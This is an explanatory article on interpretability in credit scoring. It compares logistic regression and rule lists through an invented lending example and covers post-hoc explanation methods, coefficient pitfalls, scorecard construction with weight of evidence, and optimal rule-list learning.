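# Rule-based classifiers and logistic regression: interpretability and transparency in financial decisions

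## What it means for a credit model to be interpretable

Credit scoring estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, based on what the lender knows about them. The estimate usually comes from a classifier, which assigns each case to one of a set of classes, here "will default" or "will repay". Payment firms also use classifiers to sort transactions into "fraud" and "not fraud". Interpretability is, roughly, the degree to which a person can understand how a classifier gets from its inputs to its output. Models that decide by if-then rules have a reputation for being interpretable, as does logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces regression back more than 200 years and rule-based machine learning to the 1960s. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*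 (Lipton, 2016), Fair Isaac Corporation, the company behind the FICO credit score, reported in 2011 that it trained credit models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason.

When a lender refuses a loan, the applicant may ask why, and in many places the law gives her some claim to an answer. The model's developer, the financial supervisor and the lender's validator, who checks models independently of the team that built them, may ask too, but these parties want different things from an explanation. In *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023) produced four kinds of explanation from one set of home-equity loan data: reasons for each prediction for the loan company, stress tests for the regulator, suggested changes for the applicant, and one or two summary rules for the data scientist. They warn that a model one party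 can interpret may mean little to another. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) distinguish global explanations, which describe a model's overall behaviour, from local ones, which describe a single decision. Developers, validators and regulators mostly need global explanations, while the applicant needs a local one.

### Two models for one decision

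The lender, applicants and numbers in this example are invented. The lender uses three inputs: the share of the credit limit in use, the number of missed payments last year, and years in the current job. Its logistic regression estimates the log-odds of default. The odds are the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

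log-odds of default = −3 + 3 × (share of credit limit used) + 0.9 × (missed payments last year) − 0.1 × (years in job)

The weights 3, 0.9 and −0.1 are coefficients. A coefficient is the change in log-odds when its input rises by one unit and the other inputs stay fixed. The lender computes the probability of default as 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) and refuses anyone for whom it is 0.20 or more.

The rival model consists of rules, statements of the form "if these conditions hold, give this decision". It is a rule list, so the lender reads the rules in order and the first that applies settles the case:

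1. If there are two or more missed payments, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant uses more than 0.80 of the limit and has been in the job for under three years, refuse.
3. Otherwise, accept.

Ana uses 0.90 of her limit, has missed one payment and has been in her job for two years. Her log-odds are −3 + 2.7 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.4, which gives a probability of about 0.60. Another applicant, Ben, uses 0.30 of his limit, has missed no payments and has been in his job for ten years.

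| Applicant | Limit used | Missed payments | Years in job | Log-odds | Probability of default | Equation | Rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.90 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | Refuse | Refuse (rule 2) |
| Ben | 0.30 | 0 | 10 | −3.1 | 0.04 | Accept | Accept (rule 3) |

### Built-in and after-the-fact explanations

An inherently interpretable model is one whose own form serves, or is at least meant to serve, as its explanation. Both of the lender's models may qualify. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced afterwards by a separate method, usually because the model is a black box such as a large neural network. LIME and SHAP are two such methods common in finance. LIME fits a simple model around the single case in question. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, crediting each with its average contribution over all possible subsets of the others.

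Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case against relying on separate explanations of black box models, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. If an explanation matched the model in every case, the lender could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that is needed alongside the model must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and a reader cannot tell whether a particular case is one of them.

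Rudin adds that matching a model's outputs is easier than matching how it reaches them. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be rearrested mostly use age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an imitation model that uses race could reproduce most of the predictions. Someone reading the imitation would then wrongly conclude that the original used race.

In *Explainability in machine learning*, Cickovic and Serafino (2026), of the Bank of England, tested four popular explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME. They generated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of 50 inputs plus noise, fitted four kinds of model, and checked whether each method ranked the inputs in the order of their true weights. When the inputs were independent, the agreement was close to perfect. When they were mildly correlated (a median correlation of about 0.20, which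 they consider typical of credit data), the median rank agreement mostly fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some of the 500 runs it was negative. The test is a little harsh, since a fitted model may weight the inputs differently from the process that generated the data, and a method that reported this faithfully would score lower. But whether the mismatch comes from the model or the method, the rankings are a poor guide for a lender who wants to know what drives default.

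Rudin's argument is weaker against explanations that don't imitate the model, such as counterfactuals, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues class as post-hoc. For example, a lender might tell an applicant who earns £30,000 that an income of £45,000 would have got them the loan. The lender can check this by changing the income and rerunning the real model, so the explanation can be exactly true of a black box. But it covers only one route to approval, and a validator learns very little from it about the rest of the model.

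Interpretability has no settled definition. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it, and they note that NIST, the US standards institute, reverses the two definitions. They also treat both as matters of degree. Rudin doubts that an all-purpose definition is possible, and says only that an interpretable model usually has a constrained form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with what is known about the domain. One such constraint is that predicted risk must never fall as missed payments rise.

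### Three senses of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguished three meanings. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark, still sorts its models by them.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the inputs to the prediction in reasonable time. This is easy with the rule list. The equation takes a little longer because it requires three multiplications and a sum, but the reader can skip converting the total to a probability. A probability of 0.20 equals odds of 0.25, or log-odds of about −1.39, so the reader only needs to check whether the total is above or below −1.39.

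Models become less simulatable as they grow. Lipton concluded that neither linear models, rule systems nor decision trees (branching series of tests in which each path from top to bottom is a rule) are intrinsically interpretable, because a big enough one is harder to follow than a compact neural network. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) trained a classifier to predict loan default with a single equation, a product of 42 inputs, each raised to its own fitted power. Every term in the equation is visible, but hardly anyone could use it to explain a refusal. Lipton also points out that as a tree grows, the total number of branches can increase much faster than the length of any one path. Growth can therefore add much more work for the validator, who has to take in the whole tree, than for Ana, who has to follow only the path her own case took.

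A model is decomposable if each of its parts has a meaning of its own. In the equation, 0.9 is the weight on missed payments, and in the rule list, every condition is a plain statement about the applicant. The inputs must themselves be meaningful. One of the datasets that Lumadjeng and colleagues use describes card transactions by anonymised mixtures of the original variables, and a rule built on those would be simple to apply but would mean nothing to a cardholder. Lipton also cautions that weights can look intuitive and still change with the choice of inputs. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

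Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Lipton notes that training a linear model can be proven to converge to a unique solution, which is somewhat reassuring for a lender that refits its model on new data. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, classify the usual step-by-step way of growing a tree as a heuristic, which doesn't guarantee the best tree. Newer methods can find provably optimal trees and rule lists, but they require more computation. Logistic regression probably does better on this criterion and a short rule list on simulatability, so calling a model "transparent" doesn't settle which one the lender should prefer.

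### How to test the claim

Lipton's senses describe the model, but whether people understand it is an empirical question, and *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sets out how to examine it. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. They argue that it is needed when goals have not been fully specified. For instance, a lender may want its approvals to be fair but be unable to express fairness as a formula that the training procedure could optimise. They see no need for explanation where the problem is well studied or mistakes have minor consequences, and give sorting mail by postal code as an example.

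"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" distinguishes three kinds of test for interpretability. In an application-grounded test, real users do the real task. For a credit model, researchers might give lawyers actual cases of alleged lending discrimination and see whether the explanation helps them find the problem. This kind of test gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive.

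A human-grounded test still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. In forward simulation, the volunteer sees the model and Ana's three numbers and predicts the model's decision. In counterfactual simulation, the volunteer also sees the refusal and identifies what would reverse it. The second task can reveal differences between models that make the same decision. Both models refuse Ana, but the rule list would approve her if she reduced her credit use from 0.90 to 0.80, while the equation would require a reduction to about 0.30 with her other inputs unchanged. Erasing the missed payment would not be enough under either model.

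A functionally-grounded test scores models on a measurable stand-in for understanding, such as the number of rules or non-zero coefficients, and involves no people. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once earlier work, such as experiments with people, has validated the kind of model or the stand-in. They add that it may also suit immature methods, or cases where experiments on people would be unethical. They also note that researchers commonly claim that a class of models, such as rule lists or sparse linear models, is interpretable and then present algorithms to optimise within it. Nearly a decade later, Vidal and Ferry still describe simplicity as the widely used proxy for transparency. A count can compare one rule list with another, but it is much less clear how three rules compare with three coefficients, and finding out would require experiments with readers.

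### Measures of performance

Comparing models also requires measuring how well they predict. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen repayer. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

PR-AUC is the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of flagged cases that are bad) against recall (the share of bad cases that the model flags) as the cutoff moves. Its chance level is the share of bad cases, which in the data of Lumadjeng and colleagues runs from 0.17% for card fraud to 22.1% for one set of credit defaults. A PR-AUC of 0.30 would therefore be modest on that credit data but remarkable on the card data.

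*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the rarity of bad cases is the wrong reason to choose PR-AUC, although researchers often recommend it on those grounds. When a model ranks a repayer just above a defaulter, correcting the mistake raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises PR-AUC more near the top. PR-AUC therefore suits a fraud team that can check only the highest-scoring transactions. It is riskier in lending, because it can also favour improvements for groups with high default rates over those for groups with low ones.

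A credit model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the applicants it gives a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 should default. Neither AUC nor PR-AUC measures calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two models of heart-disease risk with almost equal AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776. At a cutoff of 20%, the first, which was well calibrated, selected 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the second, which overestimated risk, selected 206. The invented lender also uses a 20% cutoff, so if its equation overestimated risk in a similar way, it would reject many applicants whose true risk is acceptable.

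Fidelity is how closely a simplified model reproduces the outputs or the ranking of the model it came from. Lumadjeng and colleagues measure it with Kendall's tau-b, which compares the number of pairs of cases that two models rank in the same order with the number they rank in opposite orders, adjusting for ties; identical rankings score 1. A simplified model can predict defaults as well as the original while ranking applicants differently, so good prediction doesn't establish fidelity. A few matching decisions don't establish it either. The lender's two models give the same decisions for Ana and Ben, but different ones for an applicant who uses 0.85 of the limit, has missed no payments and has five years in the job. The equation puts this applicant's probability of default at 0.28, which means a refusal, while the rule list gives an acceptance.

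## What a logistic regression coefficient tells the reader

*Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) attributes the dominance of logistic regression in default modelling mainly to its interpretability. That reputation rests on the coefficients. Each one has an exact meaning, but on the log-odds scale, which few people use in daily life, and an analyst can change a coefficient greatly without changing any prediction.

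### From a weighted sum to a probability

The weighted sum in the invented lender's equation gives Ana log-odds of default of 0.4. Raising e to that power gives her odds of default, e^0.4 ≈ 1.49, or roughly three defaults for every two repayments. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives her probability of default, 1.49 / 2.49 ≈ 0.599.

The detour through log-odds is necessary because a weighted sum can take any value, while a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. Odds run from 0 upwards without limit, and their logarithm covers the whole number line, so the model can safely set the log-odds equal to the sum. With p for the probability of default, b for the coefficients and x for the inputs, the steps are:

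ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

p / (1 − p) = e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

The intercept b₀ is the log-odds of default for someone whose inputs are all zero. In the example, b₀ is −3, so a person on the first day of a job, with no credit use and no missed payments, has a default probability of 0.047.

Training chooses the coefficients that minimize the log-loss, the total penalty over past borrowers. Each borrower's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If Ana defaulted, her penalty would be −ln(0.599) ≈ 0.51. If Ben defaulted, his would be −ln(0.043) ≈ 3.1, which is higher because the model gave his default a much lower probability.

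### The same odds ratio, different changes in risk

Raising an input by one unit adds its coefficient to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e raised to the coefficient. This multiplier is the odds ratio. The coefficient for missed payments is 0.9, so each additional missed payment multiplies the odds by e^0.9 = 2.46 for every applicant.

| Applicant | Odds now | Odds after one more missed payment | Probability now | Probability after | Rise in probability |
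|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.49 | 3.67 | 0.599 | 0.786 | 0.187 |
| Ben | 0.045 | 0.111 | 0.043 | 0.100 | 0.057 |

Ana's probability rises by more than three times as much as Ben's. In relative terms, though, Ben's more than doubles and Ana's grows by less than a third. The odds ratio means that a missed payment multiplies the odds of default by 2.46, but it is easy to misread it as multiplying the probability. That reading is nearly right for Ben, because odds and probabilities are almost equal when both are small. For Ana it would give a probability of 1.47, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

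In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues imagine two people with risks of 0.10 and 0.25 who each add one unit of an input with an odds ratio of 5. Their risks rise to 0.357 and 0.625, so only the second person crosses a cutoff of 0.5. Neither could have seen this from the coefficient without converting odds to probabilities. The researchers also found in an experiment that skilled participants could not reliably reproduce the outputs of small logistic models from the coefficients.

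The reader can see much more easily how inputs compensate for one another. A missed payment adds 0.9 to the log-odds, as much as using another 0.30 of the credit limit, and nine more years in the job would cancel it. Ana's log-odds are about 1.79 above the lender's cutoff, so to reach it she would have to cut her credit use by 1.79 / 3 = 0.60, to about 0.30, or stay in her job for about 18 more years. If the missed payment dropped off her record, she would only have to cut her credit use to about 0.60.

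The rule list has no such fixed trade-offs between features. An applicant who has two missed payments, uses 0.10 of the credit limit and has ten years in the job has a default probability of 0.13 under the equation and is accepted. The rule list refuses the same applicant at the first rule, regardless of the rest of the file.

### What can mislead a reader of coefficients

The size of a coefficient depends on the units of its input, so a coefficient of 3 on credit use and 0.9 on missed payments doesn't show that credit use matters more. The 3 applies to a move from using none of the limit to using all of it. If the lender recorded credit use in percentage points, the coefficient would be 0.03 and every prediction would stay the same. Analysts sometimes adjust for units by multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its input. With standard deviations of, say, 0.25 for credit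 use and 0.8 for missed payments, the results are 0.75 and 0.72, so the two inputs look about equally important. But the comparison then depends on who applies. A lender whose applicants seldom miss payments would get a lower figure for missed payments from the same equation.

Correlated inputs cause more serious trouble. Suppose the file contains the same count of missed payments twice, from two credit bureaus. Coefficients of 0.45 and 0.45 would give the same predictions as 0.9 and 0, or as 2.0 and −1.1. When two inputs are nearly identical, such pairs fit the data almost equally well, so a slightly different sample may produce very different coefficients.

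A coefficient's sign can also reverse because of how the inputs are defined. Suppose each payment missed in the past year adds 0.9 to the log-odds and each one missed the year before adds 0.3. A lender that records the two-year total and the older missed payments would fit 0.9 × (total) − 0.6 × (older missed payments). The predictions are unchanged, but older missed payments now seem to reduce risk. The −0.6 is correct because a coefficient describes a change in one input with the others held fixed. With the total fixed, one more older missed payment means one fewer recent one, which changes the log-odds by 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. Sometimes the other inputs can't be held fixed. Credit utilization cannot change while the balance and the limit both stay the same, so Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, assess all three together.

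For inputs such as housing, the analyst picks one category as the reference, and the model has a coefficient for each of the others. If homeowners are the reference, renters might have a coefficient of 0.5 and people living with their parents 0.4. If renters are the reference, the coefficient for living with parents becomes −0.1. Living with parents therefore appears to raise the odds of default by about 49% in the first version and lower them by about 10% in the second, though both versions make identical predictions.

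The equation also assumes that a missed payment has the same odds ratio for everyone. Suppose it multiplies the odds by 4 for applicants who are new in their jobs and by 1.5 for the rest. If the two groups carry equal weight, a model with a single coefficient will estimate an odds ratio of about 2.45, which is wrong for both. Sudjianto and Burakov give an extreme case with two independent yes/no inputs, where risk depends only on whether the answers differ. Neither answer predicts risk alone, so a logistic regression without a term for the combination would give both inputs a coefficient of zero. Analysts can add such a term, called an interaction, but the individual coefficients then become harder to read. In the earlier example, the coefficient on missed payments would be 0.41 and would apply only to people with longer tenure. For new employees, the reader would have to add the interaction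 coefficient of 0.98.

A coefficient can change even when the analyst adds an input that is unrelated to the existing ones. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives an example with two equal groups of patients. Patients receive the treatment at random, and it multiplies the odds of the outcome by 5 in each group.

| Patients | Probability without treatment | Probability with treatment | Odds ratio |
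|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk group | 0.500 | 0.833 | 5 |
| Higher-risk group | 0.909 | 0.980 | 5 |
| Both together | 0.705 | 0.907 | 4.1 |

A model that leaves out the group gives an odds ratio of about 4.1, and one that includes it gives 5. Both figures are correct. The pooled probabilities are averages of the group probabilities, but an odds ratio calculated from those averages is generally not the average of the group odds ratios. Statisticians call this noncollapsibility. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, notes that the ratio of the two probabilities does not have this property.

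Mood's *Logistic Regression* attributes the effect to the part of the outcome that the model leaves unexplained, whose variance logistic regression fixes at 3.29. When a new input explains more of the outcome, this part can't shrink, so the total variance grows and the existing coefficients grow with it. In Mood's simulations, an input had a true coefficient of 1, and the model omitted a predictor unrelated to that input. The estimate fell to 0.95 when the omitted predictor's coefficient was 0.5, to 0.84 when it was 1, and to 0.61 when it was 2. Omitting unrelated predictors can only shrink a coefficient towards zero, and doesn't change its sign or which input within a model has the largest effect.

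The danger is therefore mostly in comparing models. If a lender adds savings to its equation and the coefficient on missed payments rises from 0.9 to 1.0, a validator might conclude that savings had been distorting the earlier estimate. Schuster, Twisk and colleagues (2021), in *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression*, warn against this inference, which medical researchers often make when an estimate moves by 10%. In their simulations, the change in a coefficient could overstate or understate the real distortion, because noncollapsibility sometimes added to the change and sometimes cancelled part of it.

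Buis (2015) answered Mood in *Logistic regression: Why we often can do what we think we can do*. A lender that only wants predictions has some reason not to worry much if the weights change when it learns more, because a risk estimate always depends on what the lender knows about the applicant.

The coefficient on credit use compares people who differ in credit use, and those people probably differ in many other ways that the lender hasn't recorded. It is easy to misread as the effect of changing one person's credit use. Under the equation, the lender would accept Ana if her credit use fell to just under 0.30, but her real risk might not fall to match. For example, if she paid off her card with money borrowed from her brother, her credit use would drop but she would still owe just as much.

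A coefficient can also be misleading because the lender usually sees repayment only for the applicants it accepted, as Sudjianto and Burakov point out. For example, the lender may have accepted people with missed payments only if they had large savings, which are not in the equation. Missed payments would then look less risky in its records than they are among all applicants, and their coefficient would be too small.

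### How lenders build a scorecard

Because log-odds are awkward, lenders have long converted the equation into a scorecard, a table that gives points for each answer or range of values. They add up the points and compare the total with a cutoff. SAS's *Intelligent Credit Scoring*, a 2017 handbook by Naeem Siddiqi, recommends using more inputs than a statistician might like, usually between 8 and 15, because a good human underwriter would not base a decision on only four or five pieces of information. It also cautions that a score gives the odds for people with that score and does not identify any individual as good or bad.

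The first step is binning, which means cutting each input into ranges. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026) bins a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers to build two scorecards, one with ranges chosen by a decision tree and the other with ranges chosen by hand. Each range had to contain at least 5% of the borrowers and include both defaulters and repayers. Risk also had to either only rise or only fall from one range to the next, with a few exceptions, such as missing values.

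The analyst then replaces each range with its weight of evidence (WoE):

WoE = ln(share of all repayers who fall in the range / share of all defaulters who fall in the range)

In Poretschkin's data, the highest of the initial income ranges contains 13.7% of the repayers and 8.7% of the defaulters, so its WoE is about 0.45. Adding this to the log-odds of repayment for all borrowers, 2.64, gives 3.09, the log-odds of repayment within the range. A WoE of zero means average risk. Szepannek (2020), in *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*, puts the defaulters' share in the numerator instead, which reverses the sign, so a reader has to check whether a positive value means lower or higher risk.

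Logistic regression then estimates one coefficient for each input, using WoE values instead of raw ones. Because a higher WoE always indicates a higher chance of repayment, every coefficient should be positive. A negative coefficient usually means that two inputs overlap, and the analyst can drop one of them or constrain the coefficients to be non-negative. Poretschkin's semi-automated procedure also removed inputs with a variance inflation factor above 10. This factor is 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of an input's variance that the other inputs explain, so a factor of 10 corresponds to an R² of 90%.

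The last step is to convert log-odds into points. The lender chooses how many points should double the odds of repayment, and what the odds should be at some base score:

factor = points to double the odds / ln 2

offset = base score − factor × ln(odds of repayment at the base score)

score = offset + factor × ln(odds of repayment)

Doubling the odds adds ln 2 to the log-odds, so the factor that converts log-odds to points is the chosen number of points per doubling divided by ln 2. The documentation of toad, a software package for building scorecards, uses odds of 50 to 1 at 600 points and 20 points per doubling, which gives a factor of 28.85 and an offset of 487.12.

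On this scale Ana scores 487.12 − 28.85 × 0.4 = 476 and Ben scores 577. The minus sign is there because the invented lender's equation predicts default. The cutoff of 0.20 corresponds to repayment odds of 4 to 1, or 527 points. Each missed payment lowers the score by 0.9 × 28.85 = 26 points. The table below converts the whole equation into a small scorecard in which everyone starts at 574 points. The points for each range come from applying the equation to a typical value in that range, which keeps the example short. A real scorecard would estimate a WoE from data.

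| Input | Range | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of limit used | up to 0.20 | −9 |
| | over 0.20 to 0.40 | −26 |
| | over 0.40 to 0.60 | −43 |
| | over 0.60 to 0.80 | −61 |
| | over 0.80 | −78 |
| Missed payments last year | none | 0 |
| | one | −26 |
| | two or more | −52 |
| Years in job | under 3 | +4 |
| | 3 to under 8 | +16 |
| | 8 or more | +29 |

The lender refuses anyone with 527 points or fewer. Ana gets 574 − 78 − 26 + 4 = 474, and Ben gets 574 − 26 + 0 + 29 = 577. Anyone can check these totals without understanding logarithms.

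In a scorecard based on WoE, the points for a range are the factor times the coefficient times the WoE. Poretschkin's semi-automated card gives +8 points for no payments 30 to 59 days late, −13 for one and −28 for two or more. Dividing these points by the factor and the WoE values gives a coefficient of about 0.5. The coefficient would have been 1 if this had been the only input, but the card also counts payments 60 to 89 days late and 90 or more days late, which probably carry much of the same information.

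The conversion works for any model that produces log-odds. Sinay, Jiang and Jennings (2025) apply it to a machine-learning model in *Cubic Ridge Regression for Scaling Machine Learning Credit Risk Scores*. Some newer methods skip the conversion and learn whole-number points directly.

### What binning gives up and what it leaves unsolved

Binning lets the model fit relationships that a single coefficient cannot, such as one that rises and then falls. In Poretschkin's manual card, people with no property loans lose 3 points, those with one or two gain 3, and those with four or more lose 8. A table of points also makes odd results easy to spot. On the same card, borrowers with no recorded income gain 2 points, while those with a monthly income of up to 5,000 lose 2 or 3, so a low earner would score better by leaving the question blank. Szepannek notes that regulation may forbid a scorecard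 from rewarding people who withhold information.

The drawback is that everyone within a range gets the same points. On the invented card, an applicant who goes from 0.80 to 0.81 of the limit loses 17 points, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of default by 1.8, but going from 0.81 to 1.00 loses no further points. Using ranges also changes what Ana needs for approval. At 0.30 of her limit she would have 526 points, two short of approval, because her two years in the job earn only the points for a year and a half. She would need to get down to 0.20.

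Szepannek considers the overall loss of information comparatively small. This seems right for accuracy, but individual applicants can still notice the difference. Poretschkin's two cards have AUCs of 0.852 and 0.850, but someone using 58% of their credit limit loses 12 points on the semi-automated card and none on the manual one. Both cards are logistic regressions on the same borrowers, and someone reading only one would have no reason to suspect that the other explanation existed.

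Scorecards largely solve the problem of units, because they convert every input to points. WoE also removes the arbitrary reference category, since zero now stands for average risk, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) notes. Overlapping inputs remain a problem, although the sign checks catch the worst cases. The analyst still decides which of several similar inputs stays in the model and receives the points. Binning recodes the inputs but doesn't change the regression, so noncollapsibility remains and a predictive coefficient still need not be a causal effect.

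The model also still misses interactions between inputs. Sudjianto and Burakov observe that using 85% of a credit limit has the same weight of evidence (WoE) in a fifteen-year file with no late payments as in a two-year file with recent late payments. They propose a conditional WoE, which measures how much an input changes the log-odds once the rest of the file is known. If similar applicants have a 10% risk of default and learning this applicant's credit use raises the estimate to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25 and the conditional WoE is ln 2.25 = 0.81 (here a positive value means more risk). But the conditional WoE can differ for every applicant, and estimating it takes a much more complicated model, so the lender could no longer print it as a short table.

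Lenders have simpler remedies that keep the scorecard. They can split applicants into groups and build a separate card for each, which Szepannek calls segmentation. They can also add an input for a particular combination, such as using more than 0.80 of the limit and having been in the job for under three years. The second rule in the invented lender's rule list tests this same combination.

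## How rule lists, rule sets and trees reach and explain a decision

Rule-based models are built from such combinations. The three main forms are rule lists, rule sets and trees, and the invented lender could write the same policy in any of them.

In the rule list, the first rule that Ana matches is rule 2, so she is refused. Ben matches neither rule 1 nor rule 2, so he is accepted under rule 3, the default rule, which has no conditions.

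A rule set has no order, and the lender refuses anyone to whom at least one rule applies:

- two or more missed payments
- more than 0.80 of the limit in use and under three years in the job

Ana meets the conditions on credit use and tenure, and Ben meets none, so the decisions stay the same. The order of the rules doesn't matter here because both rules lead to refusal. If the lender added a rule to accept anyone with at least five years in the job, an applicant with two missed payments and ten years in the job would trigger two rules with opposite decisions, and the lender would need a way to choose between them.

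Written as a decision tree, the same policy has four paths:

| Missed payments | Share of limit used | Years in job | Decision | Applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two or more | not asked | not asked | Refuse | |
| none or one | up to 0.80 | not asked | Accept | Ben |
| none or one | over 0.80 | under 3 | Refuse | Ana |
| none or one | over 0.80 | 3 or more | Accept | |

Every applicant follows exactly one path through a tree, so paths can't conflict. Any tree can be rewritten as a list and any list as a tree, but the sizes may differ. According to *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019), lists can express more than trees when rules and paths have the same maximum length, so they can be more compact. *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) compares lists with sets on the size of the model and of its explanations. Sets did better when the model had to fit the training data perfectly, and lists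 did better when some accuracy could be sacrificed for a smaller model.

### How software learns the rules

Software usually grows a tree greedily. It picks the single test that best separates defaulters from repayers, splits the borrowers by it, and repeats this within each part without revisiting earlier choices. This is fast, but it can miss useful combinations of tests. For example, when risk depends only on whether two yes/no answers differ, splitting on either answer alone brings no gain.

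In *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) tested two greedy tree learners on finished games of tic-tac-toe, where the task was to tell whether X had won. A tree can represent the eight winning lines perfectly, but the two learners reached accuracies of only 90% and 94%.

The alternative is to search for the best model of a given kind. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present CORELS, an algorithm that finds the rule list with the lowest value of

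objective = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The default rule doesn't count towards the number of rules. The constant λ is the penalty for each rule, so at λ = 0.01 an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of all cases. Suppose the invented lender has records of 10,000 borrowers and a list of two rules that misclassifies 1,200 of them.

| List | Misclassified | Error share | Penalty | Objective |
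|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules | 1,200 | 0.120 | 0.02 | 0.140 |
| With a third rule that corrects 80 cases | 1,120 | 0.112 | 0.03 | 0.142 |
| With a third rule that corrects 150 cases | 1,050 | 0.105 | 0.03 | 0.135 |

CORELS would leave out the rule that corrects 80 cases and keep the one that corrects 150.

CORELS doesn't have to examine every possible list, because later rules can't undo the mistakes of earlier ones. If the first two rules of a list already misclassify 12% of borrowers, every list that begins with them scores at least 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14. Once CORELS has found a list that scores 0.135, it can discard all of those lists. When every list has been either checked or discarded, the best one found is provably optimal. On datasets with thousands of cases and hundreds of candidate rules, Angelino and colleagues generally found the best list in seconds and proved it optimal within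 about ten minutes.

The proof applies only to the training data and to lists built from the candidate rules. CORELS takes yes/no inputs, so someone has to choose thresholds such as 0.80 or three years before the search begins. Vidal and Ferry acknowledge that scale also limits exact methods, but they report that solvers for mixed-integer programs, a common tool for such searches, have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

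A lender would also need to change the objective, which treats all mistakes alike. Each rule predicts the majority outcome among the cases it decides, so it predicts default only when more than half of them defaulted. The invented lender refuses anyone with a risk of 20% or more, which treats accepting one defaulter as being as bad as refusing four repayers. The problem is worse for rare events. If 0.17% of card transactions are fraudulent, a list with no rules that lets everything through has an objective of 0.0017. A single rule adds 0.01 to the objective at the same λ, so the provably best list would never flag anything. Angelino and colleagues say that CORELS could weight the two kinds of mistake differently, but they don't develop this.

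Bayesian rule lists, which Letham and colleagues propose, give a probability for each rule instead of only a decision. The user states roughly how many rules the list should have and how many conditions each should contain. The method favours lists that are close to those sizes and fit the data. It explores them by moving, adding or removing one rule at a time, and then reports a probable list of typical size. With the settings that Letham and colleagues use, the risk attached to a rule is

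risk = (defaulters the rule decides + 1) / (all borrowers the rule decides + 2)

If the lender's rule 2 classified 200 past borrowers, of whom 70 defaulted, the estimate would be 71/202 = 0.35, with a 95% interval from about 0.29 to 0.42. With 7 defaulters among 20 borrowers, the estimate would be similar, but the interval would run from about 0.18 to 0.57, so the reader can see that the rule rests on few cases. On the tic-tac-toe data, the method found the eight winning lines and made no mistakes.

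### What a reader can learn from a rule

Rule 2 covers only people with under three years in their job, so Ana can see that the lender would accept her after one more year. Under the equation, she would have to wait about 18 years and would need to do arithmetic to find that out.

The rule also gives exact cutoffs. The lender refuses everyone who uses more than 0.80 of their credit limit and has under three years in their job, whatever else is in the file. No single regression coefficient shows where refusals begin, because that depends on the other inputs. The rule also includes an interaction between credit use and time in the job. Among applicants with at most one missed payment, high credit use counts against only those who have been in their jobs for under three years.

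Like coefficients, these rules don't establish causation. Angelino and colleagues caution that their lists only predict, so a third year in her job would change the lender's decision about Ana but wouldn't necessarily make her more likely to repay.

Thresholds create jumps in the decision that nothing in the rule justifies. An applicant who uses 0.90 of the limit, has no missed payments and has been in the job for two years and eleven months is refused, but a month later is accepted. In the equation, an extra month in the job lowers the odds of default by less than 1%. Learned thresholds can also look arbitrary. *Why Do Tree Ensemble Approximators Not Outperform the Recursive-Rule eXtraction Algorithm?* (2024) gives an example from German credit data, where a rule tests whether the credit amount is above or below 10,841.5. It is hard to see why the threshold is that figure.

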